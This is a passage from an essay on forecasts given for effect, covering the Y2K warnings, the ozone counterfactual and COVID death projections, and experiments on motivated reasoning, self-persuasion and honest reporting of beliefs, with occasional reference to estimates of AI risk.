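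But Yardeni was probably too confident. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column for programmers published in 2000, complains that he had no apparent background in software. He had progress reports for the federal government but no similar ones for businesses, so he assumed that most of the world was about as slow as Washington. Before the date, John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K effort, said the consensus among economists was that the US would lose only 0.2% or 0.3% of output and avoid a recession, according to Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession*. No Y2K recession came. One outcome can't refute a 70% forecast, but it counts in favour of the economists who saw almost no danger.

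Yardeni can't easily defend his 70% by saying that his warning worked. That defence suits a conditional forecast, such as the engineer's 30% for a dam that nobody repairs. Yardeni's figure already allowed for repairs, since he expected people to fix most computers in time and thought the remaining failures would cause a recession. If the repairs saved the economy, he was right about the danger but underestimated the people fixing it. In mid-December 1999, when they had finished nearly all the work, he was still predicting a steep drop in growth.

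His warning might also have helped cause a recession. Yardeni thought that one could begin in 1999 if consumers cut their spending and banks stopped lending to companies that seemed unprepared. AVweb's *Why the Millennium Bug Won't Bite* raised the concern that the 70% forecast would frighten investors into fulfilling it. To give a forecast that stayed accurate after people reacted to it, a forecaster would have had to weigh its effect on programmers, who might fix more systems, against its effect on frightened investors.

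### Alarm first, then reassurance

The clearest defence of raising alarm to make people act comes from Rob England, who was a Y2K "evangelist" for a software company. He told Columbia Engineering that some people had overhyped the problem but that organisations "needed panicking", because hardly anyone did much until the last couple of years. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, another column from 2000, also suggests that serious disruption could have followed if media hype had not sped up the work. Neither gives an example of someone who believed one probability and stated another. England was also speaking twenty years later, and his employer had sold software to the people he thought needed alarming.

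Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, drew wide attention to the fault with a 1993 article, which his editors titled "Doomsday 2000". He says his job was to make people wonder whether "that jerk" was right and then test their own systems. This strategy was risky if he was exaggerating, because the tests could show that he was wrong. Time's *The History And The Hype* quotes him as saying that the world economy "would stop" and that people would have no water or power. He was probably describing what would happen without repairs, but the printed quotation doesn't include that condition. By 1999 he was telling reporters that it would be safe to fly on New Year's Eve, and at midnight he was on a plane to London.

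As the date approached, officials began to worry about the opposite reaction, public panic. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with backing from the United Nations and the World Bank, wrote in its final report that its network worked mainly on maintaining public confidence in the last months of 1999. If enough people had withdrawn their savings or hoarded medicine, they could have caused shortages even if no computers failed. Senator Christopher Dodd calls the panic that comes from stockpiling "a larger problem" in RCR Wireless News' *STOCKPILE INFORMATION AS Y2K LOOMS, SENATOR SUGGESTS*.

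The Senate committee later praised Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, because his assessments had discouraged people from stockpiling goods and selling investments. Praise for that effect doesn't show that Greenspan adjusted his forecasts to achieve it. CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reports President Clinton's last official forecast of "no major national breakdowns", which was both reassuring and correct.

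Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, moved from alarm to reassurance over about nine months. In Route Fifty's *Sen. Bennett lauds Clinton's 'call to arms' for 2000* (1998), he wants greater awareness to "get everybody going". By the following May, according to Nextgov's *Tracking time* (1999), he was saying that the United States would probably be ready and that people should prepare as they would for a severe storm. The audience test can't show whether he was following the evidence or managing the public, because programmers' considerable progress had reduced the danger by then, and the public was also more likely to panic than to ignore him.

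### Why a quiet night proves so little

Successful preparations remove the evidence that they were needed, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. Aidan Davison, an environmental researcher who studied the response to Y2K with John Phillimore, told Slate that the paradox is a political problem for any policy of precaution. If few people die in a flu season after a vaccination campaign, for example, supporters can say that the campaign worked, and critics can say that the flu was never dangerous.

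The dam illustrates how little we can learn from a good outcome. Suppose a resident thinks the engineer and a sceptic are equally likely to be right. The engineer gives the dam a 30% chance of failing without repairs and a 5% chance with them, while the sceptic gives it a 1% chance either way. The town repairs the dam, and it stands for ten years. This outcome had a 95% chance if the engineer was right and a 99% chance if the sceptic was, so the resident's confidence in the engineer should fall only from 50% to 49%.

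Suppose instead the resident learns that ten similar dams that nobody repaired are all still standing. If the engineer is right about dams of this kind, the chance that all ten would survive is 0.70^10, or about 3%. If the sceptic is right, it is 0.99^10, or about 90%. The resident's confidence in the engineer should fall from 50% to about 3%.

Unrepaired cases are much better evidence of the original risk than repaired ones, as long as they are similar to the repaired ones, fail independently and received no hidden repairs. The Y2K debate is mostly about whether the countries and businesses that did little to prepare meet those conditions.

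### Did the warning defeat itself?

Quiggin thinks that what happened in unprepared countries shows the danger was small. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe and many poorer countries almost entirely ignored it. In November 1999 a British Y2K body advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the US and Australian governments withdrew some embassy staff from countries they thought unprepared. These countries had no serious failures when midnight reached Europe.

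Many small organisations in the English-speaking countries had also done nothing. In February 1999 half of small and medium-sized American businesses and more than 90% of doctors' offices had yet to address the problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Some will have caught up over the next ten months, but it is unlikely that nearly all did. Quiggin points out that unprepared small businesses and schools had few or no problems when they reopened in January.

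Supporters of the repairs reply that those who had not prepared benefited from other people's work. Software companies sent patches (corrections to existing programs) worldwide, so a shop in Naples could receive one without knowing about the bug. Repair tools also improved quickly. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that in 1996 experts put the cost of repairs at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to exceed $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few pennies. Countries that started late could learn from those that started early which power-station equipment needed attention. The Senate committee adds that foreign engineers did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and that some simply set their computers' clocks back.

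This explanation works well for off-the-shelf software, but less well for programs that banks and governments had written for themselves. Bellovin, who is sure that the danger was real, says that every program and database needed its own analysis and fix. If so, a repair at an American bank could do little for an Italian bank's programs. Quiggin makes a similar objection, and also asks why Australia didn't wait and copy others if that worked so well for Italy. One answer is that some countries have to go first, though that doesn't mean Australia had to be one of them.

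The Cooperation Center tried to show that countries' Y2K spending differed less than it seemed by dividing each country's spending by a measure of how many automated systems it had. The resulting index still ranges from 318 dollars in Sweden to 2 dollars in Bulgaria, a 159-fold difference. Cheaper tools and hidden spending may explain part of that gap, but they would have to explain a great deal of it for Bulgaria to have been as well prepared as Sweden.

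The predictions each side made before the date also help to separate the two accounts. Quiggin argued in newspaper articles in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems. Many supporters of the repairs expected unprepared countries to suffer, and the Senate committee admitted afterwards that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". De Jager told IT World Canada in January 2000 that he might have overstated his worries about other countries, perhaps because they had done work that nobody else knew about. The Cooperation Center did better, predicting from September 1999 that there would be few serious disruptions. Still, explanations offered only after the surprise, such as de Jager's, deserve less weight than forecasts made beforehand.

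Failures during 1999 were another early test, because many computers had to deal with the year 2000 before it arrived, for instance when financial years labelled 2000 began. Gartner estimated that 35% of all Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without any more repairs.

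He had good reason to expect a quiet January. Thomas, who believed in the danger, also grew confident because the number of failures wasn't rising, although he still filled his baths with water. But we would expect repaired computers not to fail whether or not the repairs had been needed. To learn whether the repairs mattered, we have to look at unrepaired computers, and Quiggin says only that some of the organisations concerned were poorly prepared. Accounting software was also a poor guide to embedded chips, which Gartner expected to fail mainly at the turn of the year.

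The best evidence on embedded chips comes from tests. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of them would fail. After testing in the last quarter of 1999, the expected rate was 0.001%, according to the Senate committee, or about 10 failures per million chips instead of 20,000 to 30,000. It is hard to credit the warnings for this drop, because engineers had mostly found chips that never needed repair. Quiggin gives a plausible reason. Changing a battery can reset a device's clock, so a lift that depended on the correct date would soon have failed.

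Tests on ordinary software support the case for the repairs. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch what an unrepaired program did, which comes close to showing what would have happened without a repair. De Jager tried this on his own computer around 1990, and after the simulated midnight it gave the year as 1984. A commenter on Quiggin's essay *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, worked on software for medical laboratories and says his team found faults that would have affected a company testing millions of patients. He thinks public panic was probably necessary to get the resources for repairs, although he had said on television that he didn't expect a problem.

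These tests show that many faults were real, but not how much damage the faults would have done. A wrong date on an invoice and a laboratory that can't process blood samples both count as Y2K failures.

Surveys before January 1, 2000 found that more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, which the public hardly noticed. Some people took this as evidence that the problem was widespread. The US president's Y2K council believed it also showed that companies could correct most faults without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin inferred from the council's answer that most small businesses had managed to "fix on failure", waiting until something broke and then repairing it. A problem can be both widespread and easy to correct, so the surveys don't show which account is right.

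Unreported failures can't explain why the worst predictions were wrong, because no country could have hidden a national power cut. Small failures, though, must have been more common than the records suggest. A bank that couldn't transfer money on 1 January had every reason to keep quiet. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described some in countries such as Britain and Germany.

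Some failures did become public. Faults affected safety-monitoring systems at seven American nuclear plants, de Jager said, and some credit-card companies charged customers twice. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for almost three hours, which *A Tale of Two Thousands* attributes to a faulty Y2K repair.

Quiggin explains why organisations would have spent so much even if the danger was small. An official who recommended waiting would save some money if all went well but take the blame for any failure, and in the United States might face a lawsuit. An official who recommended checking everything ran almost no risk, because if nothing happened, the checks had apparently worked. These incentives aren't evidence that the danger was small, because officials would have had the same reasons to check everything if it had been enormous.

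The officials escaped blame, but the people who had warned the public did not. De Jager received hate mail and death threats, and his wife asked him to take his "Y2K" licence plate off the car.

The evidence suggests that repairs prompted by the warnings are only part of the reason the predicted disasters did not happen. Predictions of power cuts and falling planes failed mainly because they were wrong about embedded chips. Large organisations that relied on old, custom-written programs would probably have had many more failures without repairs. Quiggin accepts that the work succeeded where correct dates were critical. He objects mainly to checking everything else, and he remembers advice to test microwave ovens at a government body that mainly produced reports and working papers.

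It is harder to say whether these organisations could have waited and fixed their programs as they failed. An unprepared business could get help quickly in January 2000 partly because large businesses had already repaired their programs and had extra staff standing by. If everyone had waited, they would all have needed the same programmers in the same week. Quiggin may be right that fixing on failure worked for the few who tried it, but this doesn't show it would have worked for everyone.

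Researchers could have gathered better evidence at the time by comparing the number of failures in doctors' offices that had made repairs with the number in offices that hadn't. Australia's official evaluation of its A$12 billion effort was a 17-page report that did not try to compare costs and benefits. Quiggin found that 25 years later hardly anyone had changed their mind.

### Ozone without the ban

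Scientists have a much better idea of what would have happened to the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, and they later strengthened it into a ban.

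In their 2009 paper *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?*, the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his co-authors used a computer model that simulates atmospheric chemistry and circulation together. In one run, CFCs and similar gases followed the path expected under the treaty. In another, their production kept growing by about 3% a year.

Without the treaty, the simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic hole became a year-round loss over both poles. In the 2050s, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere also collapsed, because changes in atmospheric circulation had cooled the air there enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

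This simulation had much more evidence behind it than an economist's guess, though a simulation can be just as wrong. Chemists had measured the reactions in laboratories, and instruments on aircraft had detected high levels of reactive chlorine in the Antarctic hole where ozone was disappearing. Scientists can also compare the run with the treaty against the real atmosphere. Most importantly, the damage had begun before the ban and stopped getting worse once chlorine levels fell, so the evidence of danger doesn't rest only on a disaster that didn't happen.

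The simulation is still a conditional forecast. Newman and his co-authors could calculate what a given amount of CFCs would do to ozone, but they had to assume that production would keep growing for decades, which is the least certain part of the forecast. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty, and voters alarmed by the Antarctic hole might well have demanded more national bans. The 67% loss is good evidence of what unlimited CFCs would have done, but weaker evidence of how much the Montreal Protocol itself prevented.

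### The 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a forecast of deaths from COVID-19. If nobody tried to control the disease or changed their behaviour, they expected about 81% of the population to catch it, and about 510,000 people to die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that about 0.9% of those infected would die.

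They called this scenario unlikely in the same passage and also forecast what would happen under other policies. Isolating the sick and protecting the elderly might halve the deaths, but about 250,000 people in Great Britain would still die. Only much stricter measures could keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. A week later, the British government ordered people to stay at home.

On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with these restrictions, deaths in the United Kingdom were unlikely to exceed 20,000. Critics said he had cut his forecast from 500,000 and admitted that the original was wrong. He denied this the next day. The estimate of 500,000 assumed no controls, while the estimate of 20,000 assumed the controls that the country had just introduced. The engineer would face the same accusation if she put the risk at 30% before the council repaired the dam and 5% afterwards.

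Of Ferguson's two forecasts, only the one of 20,000 deaths could be tested, and it was far too low, though many critics remember him for exaggerating. British hospitals alone had recorded more than 20,000 deaths by 25 April, and by mid-2022 about 200,000 people in the United Kingdom had died with COVID-19 on their death certificates.

Nobody can test the forecast of 510,000 deaths directly, but later evidence helps in judging its assumptions. In October 2020, Imperial researchers reviewed antibody surveys and estimated that about 1.15% of infected people died in a typical high-income country, slightly more than Imperial had assumed in the forecast. The United States passed a million recorded Covid-19 deaths in May 2022 despite restrictions and vaccines. These figures make it plausible that the epidemic would have killed on the scale Imperial described if people had not changed their behavior.

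But even without restrictions, people would have changed their behaviour as hundreds of thousands died around them. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared American businesses across borders between areas with different rules in the spring of 2020. Customer visits had fallen by 60%, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that fall. Most of the people who stayed away did so by choice, often before any order.

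It is therefore wrong to credit the government with preventing all the deaths between the actual toll and 510,000, or to call the 510,000 a failed prediction. Estimating what the lockdown achieved would require a third figure, the number of deaths if the government had done nothing but frightened citizens had stayed at home. That number would depend partly on how frightening a forecast they had heard.

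## Experiments on how motives change beliefs and reports

Edward Yardeni raised his odds of a Y2K recession from 30% to 70% within a year, but nobody can know what odds he would have given if he had not wanted governments to act. Experimenters can test the effect of a motive by showing two groups the same evidence, giving only one group a reason to prefer a particular conclusion, and comparing their answers. If the answers differ, the motive may have changed what people believe or only what they say. To tell which, experimenters usually pay people for accuracy.

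### Wanting a conclusion and being able to defend it

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and accept it only if they find enough. They don't notice that the search was one-sided, or that they would have remembered different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

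In one of Kunda's own experiments, from 1987, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. That difference alone doesn't show an effect of motive, since heavy coffee drinkers may already have believed that coffee was harmless. But men had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, and heavy and light consumers among them found the article equally convincing. The women differed only when the article described the health risk as serious. The people who doubted the article more were therefore those it threatened, though Kunda could not randomly assign how much caffeine people consumed.

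Another experiment shows how evidence limits wishful conclusions. Students watched a man get a perfect score on history questions and expected to play a trivia game with or against him. His future opponents rated his ability lower than his future partners did, and thought luck mattered more in the game. But even the opponents rated him above average, because they could not explain away a perfect score.

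Evidence limits some risk estimates much more than others. An engineer who wants her dam to be safe still has to explain the seepage measurements. But someone who wants AI to be safe, or wants it to be dangerous enough to justify a career warning about it, can find respectable arguments for a wide range of risk estimates.

### Desire and stated probabilities

Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, found surprisingly little evidence for desirability bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of outcomes one wants. Many earlier researchers had shown only that hopes and expectations are correlated. In 1932, for example, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But people may come to prefer a candidate because he seems likely to win, or the same newspaper may shape both their preference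 and their expectation. Krizan and Windschitl therefore counted only experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was and gave participants no control over that outcome.

Most of these experiments used games of chance. People learned how many marked cards a pack contained and whether drawing one would win or lose them money, and then said what they expected.

| What people gave | Setting | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
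|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no prediction | Games of chance | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| A probability or level of confidence | Games of chance | 0.01 standard deviations |
| A probability or level of confidence | More natural settings | 0.20 standard deviations |

The effect on predictions is substantial. If half of the players would predict a marked card when drawing one loses them money, about 69% would predict one when drawing it wins them money. But the same kind of reward had practically no effect on the probabilities people gave. The effect in more natural settings is small by the usual conventions and is based on only five samples.

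Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, found the same contrast without giving participants the odds. They showed 269 students a close basketball game, promised each a candy bar if a randomly assigned team won, and stopped the video with ten seconds left. 75.4% named their own team when asked which would win, but only 48.9% did when asked which was more likely to win, although logically the two questions call for the same answer. The researchers think people treat a request for a prediction as an invitation to give a hunch.

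Experts can show this inconsistency too. In a study cited by Park and colleagues, many oil-exploration specialists predicted that a well would succeed even though they put its chance of success below 30%. This suggests that someone who says "AI will kill us" may have the same credence as someone who says "30%", and that it is better to ask for the probability.

Wishes may still affect probability estimates. Massey and colleagues (2011) collected weekly forecasts from American football fans for a season, and the fans remained too optimistic about their favourite teams despite regular feedback and rewards for accuracy. Card games also give people an exact probability and an immediate result. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people limit the influence of their wishes when they know that events will soon show whether they were right. A forecast of human extinction has neither an exact probability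 nor an immediate result.

### Good news and bad news

People's wishes might also influence how they revise their estimates. In a 2011 experiment, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked volunteers to estimate their own chances of misfortunes such as serious illness, told them how common each misfortune was among people like them, and asked again. The volunteers revised their estimates more when the news was better than expected than when it was worse.

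Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the method could produce this pattern without any optimism. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of a disease is 30% and puts her own at 10%, because her healthy habits cut her risk to a third of the average. She then learns that the average is really 20%, which is good news, so she should lower her own estimate to about 7%. But an experimenter who compares the 20% with her 10% will class it as bad news and conclude that she refused to accept it.

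Sharot and Neil Garrett replied in 2017 that the bias remained after they corrected for such problems. But in 2022, Jason Burton and colleagues found the same lopsided updating for events that were neither good nor bad, where optimism can't explain it. Economists have tried to avoid the problem by giving people clues of known reliability, which lets the researchers calculate exactly how far each person should change their estimate. David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) found that people responded differently to good and bad news about their intelligence and looks. Alexander Coutts (2019) found no difference in how people responded to news they cared about and neutral news.

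Christoph Drobner (2022) offered a possible reason for the disagreement. He gave people clues about how well they had done on an intelligence test, and varied whether they expected to learn their true result. Those who expected to find out immediately treated good and bad news alike, while those who expected never to find out updated optimistically. If this holds more widely, we should expect the most motivated reasoning in forecasts that nobody will ever check. But the participants in these experiments were mostly students and other volunteers, and they were judging themselves rather than a danger to the world.

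### Are numerate people more biased?

AI researchers are good with numbers, but an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues suggests that this skill could hurt their judgment. The team recruited about 1,100 Americans and gave some of them a small table of results from a fictitious trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Although 223 is the largest number in the table, only 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, so the cream seems to do harm.

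Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. In this version, liberals and conservatives tended to get the answer right when it suited their politics, and the gap was widest among the most numerate. Kahan proposed that numerate people use their skill selectively, checking the percentages only when they dislike their first impression. This would have been a reason to trust technical experts less on any subject they care about.

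In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in a preregistered study and could not reproduce the extra bias among numerate people. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) also found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample representative of the US population. These results leave little reason to think that numerical skill makes people more biased, but they don't show that it protects experts from bias.

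### Arguing oneself into a belief

Someone who states a risk estimate for effect wants to persuade an audience. There is much stronger evidence that wanting to persuade others changes people's beliefs than that wishing for an outcome does. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, because someone who believes what they are saying has no nervous signs to hide.

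*Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) reports an experiment in Munich in which 288 people took a short intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two, under a payment scheme that made it in their interest to answer honestly. Since half of all participants must be in the top two, accurate estimates would average 50%. The average was 57.8% among people who didn't know about the interviews and 62.0% among those preparing to persuade.

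The difference of 4.2 percentage points was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant if the researchers left out one unusually modest person who had said 5%. So they repeated the experiment with 400 more people. This time the averages were 54.4% and 60.8%, which makes the result much more believable.

Self-deception also helped contestants persuade the interviewers. Before the interviews, the computer showed each contestant a coloured ball that gave a correct hint about their result three times in four, so some contestants became more or less confident by chance. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of the contestant by about 0.3 points, even though contestants could say only one sentence, in which they named a probability. The probability they named accounted for only about half of this effect, so interviewers apparently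 also responded to something in their manner.

In a separate online experiment by Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), people who expected to persuade others also became overconfident. When they could gather information about their own performance, they did so in ways likely to give flattering results. This suggests that self-deception gets past the limit Kunda described because people who need a justification can choose where to look for one.

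Rating one's own test score is very different from judging a public danger. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) came closer to the latter by studying 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where topics included geoengineering and breaking up technology companies. The organisers assigned sides at random, so being given a side was no evidence that it was right. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not do research. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain relevant facts were to be true, and paid them for accuracy.

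One debate was on a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters then had to judge whether more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. A "yes" would help the side proposing the motion, but believing it would not make it true, and a debater who judged wrongly could lose money.

At the start of the tournaments, before anyone knew the motions, the two sides had the same beliefs about such facts. After 15 minutes of preparation they differed by 7.2 percentage points, with each side's beliefs favouring its own case. Debaters also became more confident in the merits of their side. The researchers measured this by asking whether teams arguing the same side in other rooms would win, which excluded debaters' confidence in their own skill. The two sides differed by 5.9 points on this measure.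 The debaters' willingness to give money to a charity that suited their side hardly changed before the debate.

The gap on facts was still 5.1 points after debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments, and the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Debaters had learned from their opponents, since they could now list more arguments against their own side, but their beliefs had not converged. At the two online tournaments, the researchers asked again at the end of the qualifying rounds. About 80% of the gap on facts remained the next day, after the debaters had argued about other topics.

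Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. This is good evidence that the debaters believed what they said, because anyone who was only pretending should have stopped when an honest answer could earn ten times as much. Debaters with more than the median years of experience showed a gap of about 4 points on facts, compared with 10 for the rest, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances.

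The judges, who knew debating well, predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, and overestimated the effect on factual beliefs. People in a profession can therefore know about a bias and still show it. Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the self-persuasion to preparation. Debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, and then apparently forgot that they had searched harder for those. This imbalance accounted for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence.

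These effects are about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory experiments on self-persuasion, possibly because researchers chose especially divisive subjects for the laboratory or because journals preferred striking results. The effect also varied between motions. It was more than three times its average size on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and absent on some other motions.

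### After the first number for effect

The engineer who believes her dam has a 12% chance of failing but tells the council 40% is at first exaggerating deliberately. The debating results suggest that her belief may move toward 40%, because councillors will ask her why she gave that number and she will have to look for reasons to support it.

In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith got students to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. Students paid $1 to say this later rated the task 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.45 for students who had not said it. Students paid $20 gave ratings much closer to those of the students who had not said it. Festinger proposed that people feel uncomfortable about contradicting themselves and change their belief to remove the discomfort, unless a large payment gives them an excuse.

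That explanation is now in doubt. In 2024, researchers in 39 laboratories reported a joint replication of a later experiment in this tradition, with 4,898 participants. The theory says that writing an essay against one's own view should create discomfort only when the choice is free, but writing one changed people's attitudes whether or not they felt free to refuse. People who wrote such an essay still ended up closer to its conclusion than people who wrote a neutral one, so the engineer may drift towards 40% whatever the exact mechanism.

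The engineer's belief probably won't shift much at first. If debaters on opposite sides end up about 7 points apart, each side has moved by roughly 3.5 points. For a belief near 50%, that multiplies the odds by about 1.15, and the same change in odds would take the engineer from 12% to just under 14%. Nobody knows whether such shifts add up over years of giving the same warning. The debaters changed sides from round to round, and no experiment has followed people who repeat one figure throughout a career.

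Some evidence hints that they do add up. Schwardmann and colleagues mention research showing that financial advisers put their own money into the same poorly performing funds that they earn commissions for selling. Before the 2008 crash, people in the sales departments of mortgage companies also did worse with their own property investments than colleagues elsewhere. These professionals had a lot to lose, but they had not been assigned their jobs at random, and people who already believed in a product may have been more willing to sell it.

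Self-persuasion makes the audience test less useful. In the first week, the engineer's private figure is 12%, and her notes or a frank conversation could reveal it. Years later she may sincerely believe 25%, and she would truthfully deny exaggerating. If she learned that councillors panic at large numbers, she might not change her figure. It would pass as an honest credence, even though she came to believe it only because she had once wanted to frighten the council.

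Reassuring others changes the speaker's beliefs in the same way. In the debates, proposers and opponents of a motion moved about equally far from the judges' neutral view. An employee who spends the day explaining that a company's AI is safe should therefore be as likely to come to believe it as a campaigner who argues that it is dangerous. Someone who gives an honest estimate and then defends it in public faces the same pressure, though they start from what they believe.

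In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of students the papers from a lawsuit and asked them to negotiate a settlement. Students who learned which side they represented before reading the papers disagreed much more about what was fair than students who learned it afterwards. A 2019 replication found an effect about half as large. If this applies to risk estimates, the engineer should write down her credence before she decides what to tell the council, and go back to that figure when someone asks what she really thinks.

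### Paying people for the right answer

Motives may change what people report without changing what they believe. Democrats and Republicans in the United States regularly disagree in surveys about facts such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may have different beliefs, or they may be using the question to show support for their party.

In two experiments published in 2015, John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber asked members of the public questions that supporters of the two parties tend to answer differently. They offered some participants a small reward for correct answers, which cut the gap between the parties by more than half. In the second experiment they also offered a smaller reward for "don't know", so that people with no idea had no reason to guess, and the gap shrank by about 80%. Much of the apparent disagreement had come from people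 who knew they didn't know the answer and had picked the one that flattered their side.

Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reached a similar conclusion the same year using representative samples and questions about the economy. Payment reduced the gap, but so did an on-screen message asking people to be accurate. This suggests that many people had taken a factual question as a request for their opinion of the president, and were not really lying. They answered differently once told that the researchers wanted facts.

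People sometimes give answers they are unlikely to believe. After Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at his ceremony and at Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which showed more people. Although the answer was obvious, 15% of Trump's voters chose the photograph of his smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. The Trump voters who recognised the photographs and still chose his were probably defending him rather than describing what they saw.

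Researchers disagree about how much of the gap that remains between the parties after payment is sincere. Some of it may still be pretence, because a small reward may not outweigh the pleasure of cheering for one's party. But payment may also encourage people to give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, even if they don't believe it, which would make the parties look more united than they are. Offering a small payment for "don't know" also makes the gap harder to interpret, because someone who leans towards a party-friendly answer without much confidence may prefer a guaranteed few cents.

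Later work suggests that people feign beliefs less on some subjects than on others. Adam Berinsky (2018) found little pretence among people who said they believed political rumours, such as the claim that Obama was a Muslim. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) found that even when people could earn money for accuracy, large partisan gaps remained and people looked for information from sources friendly to their party. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair used several techniques to test whether Republicans who said that fraud decided the 2020 election really believed it, and concluded that most did.

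All these experiments asked members of the public about party politics. They show that people's survey answers can differ from their beliefs even when they gain nothing except the satisfaction of expressing a loyalty. People who work on AI have loyalties too, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. This would be hard because researchers can't pay respondents for giving the correct probability of extinction.

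### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the behavioural scientist Dražen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. It relies on people's own experience being evidence about other people. For example, someone who has cheated on their taxes has reason to give a slightly higher estimate of how common tax cheating is than someone who hasn't.

Suppose researchers want to know how many scientists have ever hidden an inconvenient result. Each scientist answers yes or no, and also estimates what share of the others will say yes. The researchers then compare the actual share who gave each answer with the average prediction for it. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, and loses points if it is less common. Its score is

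log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Each scientist also earns points for predicting the shares accurately, which gives them a reason to take the predictions seriously.

An example shows why it is best to answer honestly. In this example, everyone starts out thinking the true share is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. A scientist who has hidden a result takes their own case as evidence for the higher share and expects 33% to say yes, while one who has not expects only 29%. The scientist who has hidden a result therefore expects "yes" to be more common than most colleagues predict.

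| Has the scientist hidden a result? | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.054 | −0.055 |
| No | −0.104 | +0.010 |

Each of them expects to score better by telling the truth if everyone else is honest too. The method also assumes a large group of people who would interpret the same evidence in the same way.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the serum in 2012 to study misconduct by professional research psychologists. They emailed nearly 6,000 psychologists at American universities, and 2,155 replied anonymously. They promised each respondent a donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. For one group, the size of the donation depended on how honest the answers were, as measured by the serum. Respondents only had to believe that the formula rewarded the truth, not work through it.

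| Practice | Admitted it without the serum | Admitted it with the serum |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything they had measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Stopping data collection early because the result looked right | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The serum raised admissions most for practices that psychologists found hard to defend, as we would expect if embarrassment had been holding them back. It made little difference for the most common practice, which many of them considered acceptable. This is some of the best evidence that experts misreport even in an anonymous survey, although it concerns their past behaviour and not how likely they think something is.

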